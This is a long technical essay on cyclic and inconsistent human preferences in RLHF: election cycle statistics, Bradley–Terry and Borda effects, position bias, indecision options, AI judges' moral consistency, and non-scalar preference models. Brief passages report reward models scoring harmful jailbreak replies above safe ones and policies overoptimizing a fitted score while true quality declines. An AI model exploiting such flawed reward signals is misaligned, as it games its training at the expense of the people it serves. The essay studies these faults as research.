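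This extension undermines reward models less than it seems to. In the weighted model, the probability that a labeler ranks x above y is x's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is the Bradley–Terry formula. The population therefore has no cycle, and a single score per response represents its preferences exactly. Cycles appear only because the majority in a small panel can differ from the majority in the population. If the weights differ and the set of responses stays the same, adding labelers makes the cycles disappear. The theorem is a good reason not to read much into the majorities of three annotators, but it doesn't show that the public's preferences are circular.

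### How often do real majorities form cycles?

Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, checked four collections of ranked votes for a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other one head to head:

| Votes | Number | Share without a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| Internet polls | 22,309 | 26% |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 1.3% |
| American elections | 538 | 0.4% |
| Australian elections | 328 | 0% |

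These figures don't exactly measure how often cycles occur, because ties can also leave a vote without a winner, especially in small polls, and a cycle among lower-ranked options isn't counted if another option beats all the rest. For example, the health-rationing data contain three cycles among four of the groups, but would count as having a winner because majorities preferred group E to every other group.

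A 2022 school board race in Oakland, California, produced a cycle in which Hutchinson beat Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) describes such results as rare and identifies only one earlier American case, a city council race in Minneapolis. The margins in the Minneapolis cycle were 225, 73 and 15 votes among roughly 10,000 voters, so a handful of voters could have broken it.

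Other collections of rankings give higher figures. In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), 86% of the votes had a clear Condorcet winner, another 8% had an option that at least tied with every rival, and 6% had neither. For rankings of cities, only 37% had a clear winner and 35% had neither.

The number of options and voters probably explains much of this variation. The internet polls that had a winner averaged nine options and 33 ballots, while the American elections averaged five candidates and about 71,000 voters. In an extreme case, *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats language models as the options and measures of performance, such as accuracy, speed and length of output, as the voters. Using three measures at a time, it found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects tested.

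Chat preference data are more like the internet polls, with a vast number of possible replies and only a few annotators for each. A moral survey that asks hundreds of people about a few options is more like an election, so cycles in its majorities should be rarer, and any that appear are less likely to be due to chance.

### What a pooled fit computes

The absence of a cycle guarantees that a suitable set of scores exists, but not that fitting a Bradley–Terry model will find it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that when many people's comparisons go into one model, it ranks the options by Borda count, the average share of comparisons that each option wins against the others. The reason is that at the best fit, each option's predicted wins must add up to its actual wins:

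$$\sum_{y \neq x}\sigma\big(u(x)-u(y)\big) = \sum_{y \neq x}p(x,y)$$

An option with a higher score has a larger total on the left, so it must also have won more often. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, every pair is compared equally often, and answers don't depend on presentation order.

Borda count can override a majority. Suppose three people rank the options A-B-C and two rank them B-C-A. A beats both B and C by three votes to two, so A is the Condorcet winner and there is no cycle. But A wins only 60% of its comparisons, while B wins 70% because everyone prefers B to C. The fitted model therefore ranks B first and predicts that B beats A about 58% of the time, although 60% of the people prefer A. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) also finds that fitted rewards can contradict consistent majority preferences when people compare every pair equally often.

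The ranking also depends on which other options are in the data. In the 70% cycle, all three options have a Borda count of 50%. If we add a paraphrase of C that ties with C and does just as well against A and B, then B wins 57% of its comparisons, C wins 50%, and A wins 43%. The three-way tie becomes the ranking B, C, A, although nobody's opinion has changed.

A single score fitted to pooled comparisons counts wins, so it can't fully account for how much each choice matters to the person making it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants whose users are mostly well off. Most would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so the model learns to leave it out, even though a few students badly need the information. If the model weighed how much each group gains or loses, it would favour mentioning the grant, but comparisons alone don't reveal those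 amounts.

They also tested what happens when the labels follow different standards. In hh-rlhf, annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The researchers trained reward models on each kind of label and on both together, then measured how often each model scored a harmful reply to a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards) above a safe one. The model trained on helpfulness did so 52.4% of the time, the one trained on harmlessness 3.7%, and the combined model 25.1%. A combined model can therefore give the higher score to replies that the harmlessness standard would mostly reject, even if neither group of annotators contradicts itself.

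### Is human feedback known to be cyclic?

Alignment papers often say that human preferences are cyclic, but their evidence is fairly weak. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* says that real preferences often form cycles and cites Tversky's 1969 experiments, along with work on voting. But Tversky's main evidence came from eight preselected students, and only one violation of transitivity held up on reanalysis. Raheja and Pochhi also state that human preferences contain cycles, citing a paper that treats alignment as a game between two players. None of this shows how often annotators' choices between chatbot replies form cycles.

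The cycles used to test new models are mostly artificial. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) starts from UltraFeedback, a collection of chatbot replies with ratings from GPT-4 for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. It builds cycles by changing which quality decides each comparison, so that, for example, A beats B on honesty, B beats C on helpfulness, and C beats A on honesty. This shows that switching criteria can produce a cycle, but not that people switch criteria in this way. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* also builds its test cycles from UltraFeedback ratings. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) looks for circular choices on two preference datasets, but the judges are Llama 3 language models.

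*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) treats cycles as a data-cleaning problem. Its developers train a reward model on human-verified labels, then correct or give less weight to other labels that both create cycles and contradict this model. Their combination of human and AI labelling agreed with human judgments on 84% of subjective questions, compared with 76% for human annotation alone. But if the checking model assigns one score per reply, its scores can never form a cycle, so the filter would remove real cycles along with mistakes. The paper's discussion of intransitivity doesn't report how many cycles there were.

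The most direct measurements concern a different kind of inconsistency. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of ratings that the same annotator gave to nearly the same thing. They used two datasets with ratings out of 100, PRISM for chatbot replies and PluriHarms for the harmfulness of requests. In PRISM, 19.9% of 683 such pairs differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points when two requests had the same meaning but different wording. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 for harm and a reworded version 0.

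A single set of numerical ratings always gives a consistent order, so these ratings can't show whether people's preferences form cycles. They do show that annotators can be very noisy on questions of harm, which would produce many accidental cycles if the same people compared the options in pairs. However, all the PluriHarms results on rewording come from only three pairs of requests.

The errors may also be biased in one direction. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13 points more harmful on average than the other half did, and removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that collecting more ratings wouldn't average the errors away. But someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the limits of the scale could explain part of the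 link between consistency and higher ratings. The verdicts without the less consistent annotators aren't necessarily more accurate.

These two datasets were chosen because most others never show the same item to the same person twice. Until developers collect repeated judgments and all three pairwise comparisons for some triples, nobody can say how often human feedback is circular.

### What training adds

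Training a policy on the fitted scores can turn modest errors into large ones, because under the usual objective the probability of each reply grows in proportion to e^(u/β), and dividing by a small β magnifies any error in u. If the C–A pair is missing and β is 0.1, a policy that was equally likely to give either reply becomes about 23 million times as likely to give A as C, although 70% of people prefer C.

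The same happens with position bias. For two replies with a true gap of 0.847, the better one should be about 4,800 times as likely as the other when β is 0.1. If the better reply always appeared second during data collection, the ratio falls to 32, and if it always appeared first, the ratio rises to about 710,000. As β approaches zero, the policy gives only the highest-scoring reply, which Raheja and Pochhi call preference collapse. The reply a minority prefers is then never given, even when the scores are accurate, and wrong scores can exclude the majority's preferred reply too.

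Training also favours replies that the fitted score overrates. Suppose 1,000 replies are equally good, but their fitted scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest-scoring reply will seem about 0.65 better than average, only because it has the largest positive error. Replies that benefited from appearing first or from following a shocking case have the same advantage. According to Raheja and Pochhi, the fitted score typically keeps rising as training continues, while the true quality of the replies improves at first and then declines.

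With a real cycle, training may never settle. Suppose a policy gives reply A, and developers collect new comparisons between A and C. Since 70% of people prefer C, training on the new data moves the policy to C. Comparing C with B then moves it to B, and comparing B with A moves it back to A. Each round would look like an improvement, because 70% of people prefer the new reply to the previous one.

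## Can moral comparisons be collected more consistently?

Developers can prevent many of these faults, or at least measure them, while they collect labels. They can change how they ask the questions, let people decline to choose, or use an AI system as the judge.

### Both orders, random sequences and complete triples

Showing each pair in both orders reveals position bias, but developers then have to combine the two answers. In the earlier example, with a true gap of 0.847 and a position bias of b = 0.5, averaging the two answers gives a fitted gap of 0.80, which is slightly too small. Another approach is to keep a pair only when both answers agree. Under Davidson and Beaver's model, if the two answers are independent and d is the true gap,

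$$\frac{P(x \text{ both times})}{P(y \text{ both times})} = e^{(d+b)+(d-b)} = e^{2d}$$

The bias cancels, but the gap doubles to 1.69, so the fitted model predicts that x wins 84.5% of the time instead of 70%. For a policy trained on these scores, doubling every gap has the same effect as halving β. The filter also discards 45% of the pairs in this example, and more when the options are closer in score.

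Developers could correct the doubling by halving the scores, but only if people contradict themselves because of noise. If seven people in ten firmly prefer x and three firmly prefer y, nobody contradicts themselves, so the filter keeps every answer and the gap stays at 0.847.

Randomising the sequence of questions stops an order effect from pushing everyone's answers in the same direction. Earlier cases still affect later ones, so the answers from one session remain correlated. Asking more people fewer questions each reduces the effect of this correlation. If any two answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.05, then 3,000 answers from 50 people carry about as much information as 760 independent answers, while 3,000 answers from 300 people carry about as much as 2,070.

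Measuring consistency requires the opposite, which is many answers from the same person. For three options, the cost rises like this:

| Questions for one triple | Answers | What they can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the three pairs, once | 2 | A ranking, even if the person's preferences form a cycle |
| All three pairs, once | 3 | Cycles, including those caused by slips or position bias |
| All three pairs, in both orders | 6 | Position bias across the group |
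| All three pairs, in both orders, twice | 12 | How often people change their answer when the question is identical |

Developers can check for cycles in a small sample instead of a whole dataset. Suppose 50 workers each judge five triples, which gives 250 cases, and go through the three pairs in each triple four times, twice with the options in each order. Each worker would give 60 answers, the length of one session in the repeated kidney study. The total would be 3,000 answers, less than 2% of the number of training rows in hh-rlhf. We could count a cycle as real only if the same cycle appears in at least three of the four rounds. Workers with consistent rankings who get one question in ten wrong would meet this standard about 0.2% of the time, so we would expect fewer than one false cycle among the 250 cases. If 25 of the cases were real cycles, about 18 would meet it. If all the workers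 answered at random, three or four cases would. Position bias alone couldn't produce any, because swapping the options would reverse the cycle.

Comparing every pair in a small set of options requires fewer answers per triple than testing each triple separately. Seven options form 21 pairs and 35 triples, so asking about each pair four times takes 84 answers, or 2.4 per triple instead of 12. However, the triples share pairs, so a single mistaken preference can create several cycles.

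Repeating questions doesn't remove a real cycle, and someone still has to decide what to do about it. Researchers who repeat questions also can't tell a lasting change of mind from noise unless they keep the dates of the answers.

### Letting people decline to choose

All of these designs force people to pick an option. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when people can decline to pick one. They asked participants 15 questions about which of two patients should get a kidney. Sixty people had to choose a patient, while another 62 could also answer that they would flip a coin. The second group chose the coin flip in 275 of their 930 answers (30%).

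Developers might handle these answers by discarding them or by counting each as half a vote for each patient. Neither method reproduces what people do when they have to choose:

| | Share of votes for the more popular patient |
|---|---|
| Forced choice | 83% |
| Coin allowed, coin answers discarded | 89% |
| Coin allowed, coin answers split equally | 77% |

If the two groups were otherwise alike, people who would have preferred the coin must have chosen the more popular patient about 71% of the time when they had to choose. So they leaned towards one patient but didn't want that preference to decide the outcome. McElfresh and colleagues report that both differences from forced choice are statistically significant, but their test treats all the answers as independent, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks.

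Forcing people to choose can lead a reward model to overstate a small difference. When two patients differed only in that one had three drinks a week and the other had four, people who had to choose overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker. When they could flip a coin instead, most did, which suggests they thought a difference of one drink a week shouldn't decide who gets a kidney. But under the Bradley–Terry formula, near-unanimous choices imply a large difference in value. If 95% of people chose the lighter drinker, the fitted gap would be 2.9, more than three times the gap between the light drinker with cancer and the heavy drinker in the original kidney survey.

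A second survey examined why people decline to choose. The researchers fitted several models to each of 106 people who had used the coin at least once. For 29 of them, the best fit was a model in which people decline when the patients are about equally deserving. For 22, it was a model in which people decline when both patients are highly deserving, and for 30 it was a neural network, which doesn't show why they declined. Each fit used only 20 answers, so the best-fitting model is unreliable for any one person, but the results suggest that people don't flip the coin only when they see the patients as about equally deserving.

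How often people decline to answer also depends on the instructions. In the second experiment of *Norm conflicts and morality* (Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer, 2026), 1,013 people judged 24 dilemmas about sacrificing one person to benefit others, and could skip any of them. The researchers told one group that people typically skip at most 10% of the time when they are undecided, and that answering is better than skipping. They told the other group that people skip at least 25% of the time, and that skipping is better than answering by mistake. In dilemmas where the rule against killing conflicted with the total good at stake, the first group skipped about 2% of the time and the second about 13%. A developer therefore can't treat the share of skipped questions as the share that people find too hard.

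People used the skip option mainly when they felt torn. In a third experiment with 605 people, skips were slower and more common in the dilemmas with a conflict. The few skips in the other dilemmas were quick and look like careless guesses. The option may also improve the answers that remain. Among people who chose action in a conflicting dilemma, either by making the sacrifice or by stopping one already planned, torn and confident answers were about equally common without the option, but confident answers led by 12 percentage points with it. Among people who chose inaction, the lead rose from 17 points to 27. The margins of error overlap, and some increase is inevitable when the least confident people can opt out. People in these experiments also judged single actions, so the results don't show how they would use a skip option when comparing two.

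Letting people decline to choose should remove some false cycles. The person described earlier, who can't compare restoring people's hearing with saving a language, gives circular answers a quarter of the time when forced to choose. With the option to decline, that person would decline two of the three pairs and choose only on the third. Someone with a real cycle has a definite preference on every pair, so the option wouldn't remove it. None of these studies compared the number of cycles with and without the option to decline.

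### What people say while they choose

Interviews give more detail about where inconsistent answers come from. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 Americans to think aloud while choosing between two kidney patients in each of three pairs. Two of the pairs were the same for everyone and came from the earlier kidney study's controversial questions.

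Some participants described rules that can produce cycles. One put years of life first and looked at the number of dependents only if the years were close, which is a lexicographic semiorder. Another ignored a two-year difference in waiting time because it was small, then decided by life expectancy, much as in the similarity heuristic. A third gave waiting time more weight in one pair than in another because the first pair's patients were closer on everything else. Three pairs are too few to show whether anyone's choices formed a cycle, and people's explanations may not match how they decide. But the rules that psychologists proposed for gambles seem to resemble how some people think about patients.

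Four participants changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while explaining their choices. Six were unsure of their judgments, and several wanted more information. One participant imagined that a patient's dependent was a child and based their choice on that. If the same participant imagined an adult the next day, they might choose differently even though their moral views hadn't changed. Fuller descriptions would remove this source of inconsistency, but they would not change the rules people use to ignore small differences.

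Flanigan and Si went back to the transcripts and looked for signs of indecision, such as hesitation, hedging and discomfort with choosing. They found at least one sign in 18 of the 20 interviews. In eight interviews, they found signs on at least two of the three questions. They coded the transcripts using a language model as well as human readers, and some of these signs, such as hedging, are common in ordinary speech.

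### What an undecided answer can teach a model

In Flanigan and Si's model, a person holds several priorities, each with a weight. For a given pair, each priority may favour x, favour y or be irrelevant. Let s_x be the weighted evidence for x and s_y the weighted evidence for y. The person is indifferent if the total, s_x + s_y, is too small. They are in conflict if the total is large enough but

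$$|s_x - s_y| < \tau\,(s_x + s_y)$$

where τ is a threshold between 0 and 1. Otherwise they prefer the option with more evidence.

Suppose someone is choosing between their mother and a thousand strangers, and s_x is 0.4 and s_y is 0.5. The difference is 0.1 out of a total of 0.9, so with a threshold of 0.25 the person is in conflict. For a sandwich and a plastic bag, both numbers are zero and the person is indifferent. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between the two numbers, so it can't distinguish conflict from indifference.

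Flanigan and Si used simulated people to test what happens when a model learns from forced answers. Each person gave weights to five priorities, and the model estimated those weights from the person's choices between candidates for a scarce resource. When undecided, the simulated people tossed a coin, followed their most important priority, or favoured the candidate most like themselves. The estimates assumed that all answers came from a Bradley–Terry model.

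| When undecided, the person | Average loss per decision | Loss on the worst decision |
|---|---|---|
| tosses a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| follows their top priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| favours whoever is most like them | 2.6% | 39% |

The losses are percentages of the range between the best and worst available choices. Most decisions were therefore nearly as good as possible, but the learner could make serious mistakes in rare cases. Its estimates of the weights were also off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error, so they would be a poor guide to what the person values.

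In a second test, the simulated people could report their indecision. With a moderate amount of indecision, the learner needed about 25 questions to bring its total error in the weights below 0.05, out of a maximum of 2. After 100 questions the error was 0.014. A learner that received only forced answers still had an error of 0.16, even though those answers followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. A learner that discarded the undecided answers had an error of 0.34.

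Undecided answers are useful because they narrow down a person's possible weights more than choices do. Choosing one option shows only that the evidence for it is stronger, which many different weights could explain. Being unable to choose means that the two sides are nearly equal or that neither matters much, and fewer weights fit that. Having people say which of these was the reason made almost no difference, so a single "can't decide" button may be enough.

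The simulations probably overstate how much an "undecided" option would help with real labelers. The simulated people reported their indecision accurately apart from some noise, but real labelers might choose the option to avoid effort. The learner also chose each question to be as informative as possible, which most label collection doesn't do. The learner could estimate a person's thresholds along with their weights and still learn almost as quickly, but only because the thresholds never changed. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer's results suggest that real thresholds depend on the instructions, so developers would need to keep the wording fixed. Forced answers worked better at the highest thresholds, where the simulated people were undecided about most pairs.

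### Priorities that no single pair can express

Some moral priorities concern a whole pattern of decisions. Someone may want an allocation rule to spread benefits evenly or treat similar people alike. A pairwise question covers one decision, and the answer may depend on what happens in the others.

In Flanigan and Si's simplest example, a rule must give each of two goods to one of two people, a or b. Someone who cares about equality wants each person to get one good. If we ask them who should get the first good, their answer is a if b will get the second, and b if a will. If they don't know who will get the second, the two arguments cancel out. The same is true when we ask about the second good.

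Now suppose that equality has a weight of 0.9 for this person and helping family has a weight of 0.1, and that a is a relative. Equality doesn't favor either recipient in either question, so the person chooses a both times to help family. The learner infers that the person cares only about family, so it gives both goods to a. By the person's actual weights, that outcome scores 0.10, while giving one good to each recipient scores 0.95.

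Flanigan and Si prove that when the arguments from a priority cancel exactly in every pair, adding or removing that priority doesn't change the pattern of answers. No method that relies only on pairwise questions can therefore estimate the priority's weight, however many are asked.

If the arguments don't cancel exactly, the learner can be misled in another way. Suppose someone wants person a to receive slightly more than half of the goods, say 55%. Giving one good to each person comes closest to this, but giving both to b would be worse than giving both to a. So when they choose who gets one good without knowing where the other will go, they have slightly more reason to choose a. They choose a more often in both questions, and the learner gives both goods to a.

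Flanigan and Si also note that such priorities can produce circular choices across pairs. Such a cycle would suggest that the questions left out something the person cares about, and reversing one of the answers wouldn't fix that. They propose asking people to state their priorities first and then using these to interpret the comparisons, but they have not yet tested this for priorities about whole rules. The method would also require turning statements such as "treat people equally" into formulas, which people might do in different ways.

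### Are AI judges steadier?

Many developers now use AI systems to label comparisons. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale et al., 2024) estimated that this was more than ten times cheaper than using people. At that price, developers can easily ask every question in both orders, and they often have to. Lee and colleagues found position bias in their AI judges, especially the smaller ones, so they asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

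Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, use both methods described above. When they train a policy directly on preferences, they keep only the pairs on which their judge gives the same verdict in both orders. When they use the judge to reward a policy during training, a reply earns 1 if it wins in both orders, 0.5 if it wins in one and 0 if it wins in neither. Averaging the two verdicts keeps many close pairs that the filter would remove.

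These systems judge the general quality of replies. Wasson and colleagues tested whether AI judges are consistent about right and wrong, using the seven moral principles from the human experiment. They sorted existing scenes into six sets, from the most to the least serious, each with one violation of each principle. Five language models compared all 21 pairs in each set, in both orders, which produced 60 choice sets.

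Before a model produced any text, the researchers recorded the probability that it would answer "1" or "2". The same prompt always gives the same probabilities, so they didn't need to repeat questions, and sampling error couldn't have caused any of the cycles they found.

| Model | Sets meeting weak stochastic transitivity (of 12) | Sets fitting a random utility model (of 12) | Same ranking or violations in both orders (of 6) |
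|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 36 of 60 | 13 of 60 | 4 of 30 |

Random preferences would almost never meet weak stochastic transitivity with seven options, so 36 out of 60 is far better than chance. But the models were less consistent than the people in the human experiment, all 28 of whom met it, though pooling across scenes may have made them look more consistent than they were. The models were also rarely decisive, as only eight sets followed one ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair, and six of those came from GPT-5.2.

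A judge with a clear ranking can still violate the triangle inequality, so the low number of sets that fit a random utility model is less worrying than it looks. GPT-5.2, for example, ranked the third set the same way in both orders but violated the inequality both times. When the probabilities are exact, even a tiny violation counts, whereas in an experiment with people it could easily be due to chance.

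Swapping the options caused larger problems, changing the ranking or the triples that violated transitivity in 26 of 30 cases. The size of these changes varied. In the three sets where GPT-5.2's ranking changed, only four of the 63 pairs switched places. In the fifth set, Gemini reversed its preference on 20 of the 21 pairs, which means it favoured the same position both times, whatever the scenes described.

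Both of Gemini's rankings of that set were perfectly transitive. A judge with a strong position bias can pass a transitivity test if the scenes always appear in the order of a fixed list, because its preferences then follow the list. So a transitivity test that presents the scenes in only one order can't show that a judge is weighing the moral content at all.

The models looked much more consistent when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets. Four of the five then met weak stochastic transitivity and fitted a random utility model. All four ranked physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad, as did most people in the human experiment. Gemini had failed the random utility test on every individual set. For three of the models, the averaged ranking matched none of the individual rankings. The researchers say this is true of all four,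 but GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is identical to its ranking of the fourth set in both orders.

This average combines two steps. Averaging over the two orders is a reasonable way to cancel position bias, but averaging over the six sets mixes judgments about different acts and can hide that a model ranks cruelty above cheating in one set and below it in another. Because the researchers did both at once, their result doesn't show which step produced the tidy ranking. They have published all 60 sets of probabilities, so anyone could check by averaging over the orders alone.

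Averaging can also create a cycle. Suppose that in one set of comparisons, a judge chooses x over y with a probability of 90%, y over z with 60%, and x over z with 90%. In another set, the probabilities are 20%, 90% and 0%. Each set on its own fits a single ranking, but the averages are 55%, 75% and 45%, so x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x. This resembles a Condorcet cycle, except that the conflicting rankings come from one judge.

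The five models all date from early 2026 or before and answered without reasoning first. Wasson and colleagues left out Anthropic's Claude models because they couldn't get the probabilities they needed. They say it is an open question whether reasoning would make the choices more transitive. It could help by making a model process both scenes before giving a number, and Lee and colleagues found that asking for an explanation first consistently brought AI labels closer to human ones. But reasoning doesn't seem to remove position bias. Xu and colleagues' judge explains its verdict on each criterion before choosing a reply, and they still had to shuffle the replies in training and query the judge in both orders afterwards.

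## Do models without a single score do better?

A general preference model predicts the choice for each pair directly, so unlike a single score, it can reproduce a cycle. These models often beat Bradley–Terry models on standard benchmarks, usually by a small margin. But a single score could in principle get nearly every answer on those benchmarks right, so the gains are weak evidence that representing cycles helps.

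### Storing a cycle in a plane

The most direct approach is to have a language model read both options together and predict which one people will choose. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* points out two drawbacks. Comparing 30 replies with one another takes 435 separate predictions, and each prediction depends on which reply comes first, even if developers shuffle the replies during training. The paper's own model reads each reply once and turns it into a vector, which is a list of numbers. With two numbers per option, each option is an arrow in a plane, and the strength of preference is

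$$v(x,y) = x_1y_2 - x_2y_1 = |x|\,|y|\,\sin(\theta_y-\theta_x)$$

Here x₁ and x₂ are the coordinates of option x's arrow, |x| is its length, and θ_x is its direction, measured anticlockwise. Swapping the options reverses the sign, so the model is always antisymmetric. Option x beats option y if y's arrow lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from x's.

Suppose A, B and C have arrows of length 1 that point to 0°, 120° and 240°. B is then 120° anticlockwise from A, C is 120° from B, and A is 120° from C. The sine of 120° is 0.866, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a strength of 0.866, which means winning 70.4% of the time. Shortening each arrow by about 1% gives the 70% cycle that a Bradley–Terry model turns into a three-way tie.

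The Bradley–Terry model is the special case where each option x has the arrow (u(x), 1), which reduces the formula to u(x) − u(y). These arrows all end on the same horizontal line above the origin, so they span less than half a turn and can't form a cycle.

A single plane cannot represent a cycle of three options together with a fourth option that beats all three. The arrows in a three-way cycle surround the origin, so no fourth arrow can have all three within half a turn anticlockwise of it. The majorities in the health-rationing experiment had this pattern, since group E beat every other group while A, B and C formed a cycle. Two planes can represent it if the model adds the strengths from both, with the cycle in one plane and E's advantage in the other. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* proves that with enough planes, the model can represent any antisymmetric table.

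### Adding a score to the arrows

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* keeps a score for each option and adds the arrows to it:

$$v(x,y) = \underbrace{u(x)-u(y)}_{\text{transitive part}} + \underbrace{x^{\top}Wy}_{\text{cyclic part}}$$

The last term is the same arrow product in matrix notation. An option that beats everything can have a high score, so the arrows can represent cycles among the rest. The paper tested this on artificial sets of four replies, in which one reply beat the other three and those three formed a cycle. The combined model learned the pattern faster and more accurately than a model with arrows in two planes, and a model with arrows in one plane failed to learn it.

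The paper also states that for any fixed number of planes, there is some cycle for which the model can't also represent an option that beats every member. But its proof covers only one arrangement of the arrows, in which every plane contains a copy of the same cycle. That cycle would fit in a single plane, leaving a second plane for the dominant option. The separate score may make learning easier, but the proof doesn't show that it is necessary.

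The two parts are also not fully separate. Unless the arrows average to zero, some options do better than average in the cyclic part, which then contains a second, hidden score. In one trained model, the average arrow was (0.13, −0.51), about half the length of a single arrow. The paper acknowledges that the cyclic part may include some transitive preferences, so its size doesn't measure how circular people's judgments are.

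### Where do the gains come from?

The models in both papers were trained on about 80,000 preference pairs from the Skywork collection, starting from two small language models, Gemma-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, the arrow model predicted every comparison correctly in four artificial sets of cycles, while Bradley–Terry models got 50% to 63% right. A ranking can get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so 63% is close to the limit of 67%. The result shows that arrows can store a cycle, but not that they can predict one among new replies, because the test comparisons came from the same dataset as the training comparisons.

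The paper's appendix describes two examples as cycles that form even when the criteria stay the same. In one, "some evaluators" prefer a reply about the right institution despite its errors, while others prefer a thorough reply about a different institution. Because the paper attributes these different reasons to different people, this would at most be a cycle in pooled opinions. The paper also doesn't report anyone making these choices.

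The first paper reported that Gemma's average on RewardBench, which tests whether a model picks the better of two replies, rose from 74.9% with Bradley–Terry to 80.3% with one plane of arrows. The second paper repeated the comparison and reported 79.8% and 81.0%. The arrow model did about as well as before, so most of the original gain came from the first paper's weaker Bradley–Terry model.

The second paper also used RewardBench 2, a harder test with four replies per question:

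| Percentage correct | Gemma, average | Gemma, safety | Llama, average | Llama, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.9 | 80.7 | 70.1 | 92.7 |
| Arrows in one plane | 55.3 | 78.0 | 70.1 | 92.2 |
| Arrows in two planes | 56.4 | 81.1 | 69.7 | 92.2 |
| Score plus one plane | 57.6 | 82.0 | 71.0 | 92.9 |
| Score plus two planes | 57.1 | 83.8 | 70.7 | 92.7 |

Arrows alone do no better than Bradley–Terry overall. The best combined model gains 1.7 points with Gemma and 0.9 with Llama. These gains are not much larger than the effects of minor design choices. Removing one feature at a time from the combined model changed the average by between −1.1 and +0.6 points, and raised it in three of 12 cases.

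The ability to represent cycles can't directly explain these gains. Each RewardBench question has one better and one worse reply, and most RewardBench 2 questions have one correct reply and three incorrect ones. No cycle can occur among these replies, so a perfect single score would get all these questions right. The extra numbers may instead make the models easier to train. Researchers could test this by comparing the arrow model with an equally large model whose extra layer still ends in a single score.

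None of these benchmarks uses moral dilemmas. The closest is the safety category, which covers requests that a chatbot should refuse. In that category, the combined models did better than Bradley–Terry with Gemma, but almost the same with Llama. In the first paper's safety results, Bradley–Terry beat all four sizes of arrow model with Gemma.

The results are also mixed when researchers use these models to train a policy. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* trained policies in three rounds and had GPT-4 compare their replies with GPT-4's own replies. In one setting, the arrow-trained policy won 48% of these comparisons after the third round and the Bradley–Terry policy won 44%, but the arrow-trained policy's replies were a fifth longer. After a correction for length, the Bradley–Terry policy led by 42% to 38%, and it also led in the other three settings.

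The combined model did better on this measure. After three rounds of training with the Gemma-based models, its policy had a length-corrected win rate of 44.8%, compared with 40.1% for Bradley–Terry. But in the first round, its training schedule doubles the weight of the score and gives the cyclic part no weight. The combined model already led by 3.0 points after that round, so most of its final 4.7-point lead appeared before the cyclic part affected the policy's training. The early lead might come from a better score or from the doubling.

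### Training a policy when no reply wins

When preferences form a cycle, most people would prefer some other reply whichever one the policy gives. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a different goal:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Here π is the policy, π′ is any rival policy, and P is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers π's reply to the rival's. The solution is a Nash equilibrium of a game between the two policies, and no rival can beat it more than half the time. Voting theorists call such a solution a maximal lottery because it may choose among the options at random. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) describes the connection.

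Suppose that three kinds of advice form an uneven cycle, in which A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 60%:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average | Chance in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 90% | 40% | 65% | 2/7 (29%) |
| B | 10% | | 70% | 40% | 1/7 (14%) |
| C | 60% | 30% | | 45% | 4/7 (57%) |

Each option's chance is proportional to the winning margin in the comparison it isn't part of. The margins are 80 points for A over B, 40 for B over C and 20 for C over A, so the chances of C, A and B are in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1. C appears most often because it beats A only narrowly, so the policy needs a lot of C to stop a rival from gaining by always giving A. We can check the result for a rival that always gives A. It ties with A, beats B 90% of the time and beats C 40% of the time:

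$$\tfrac{2}{7}(0.5)+\tfrac{1}{7}(0.9)+\tfrac{4}{7}(0.4)=0.5$$

Rivals that always give B or always give C also win exactly half the time.

A single score gives a very different answer. If people compare every pair equally often, a Bradley–Terry model ranks A first, then C, then B, in line with the averages in the table. It predicts that A beats C 63% of the time, although 60% of people prefer C. With β at 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the trained policy produces A 99.5% of the time.

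*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) adds that many developers keep only the majority verdict for each pair before fitting the model. The model then ranks options by how many majority comparisons they win. In this example, each option wins one, so all the scores would be equal.

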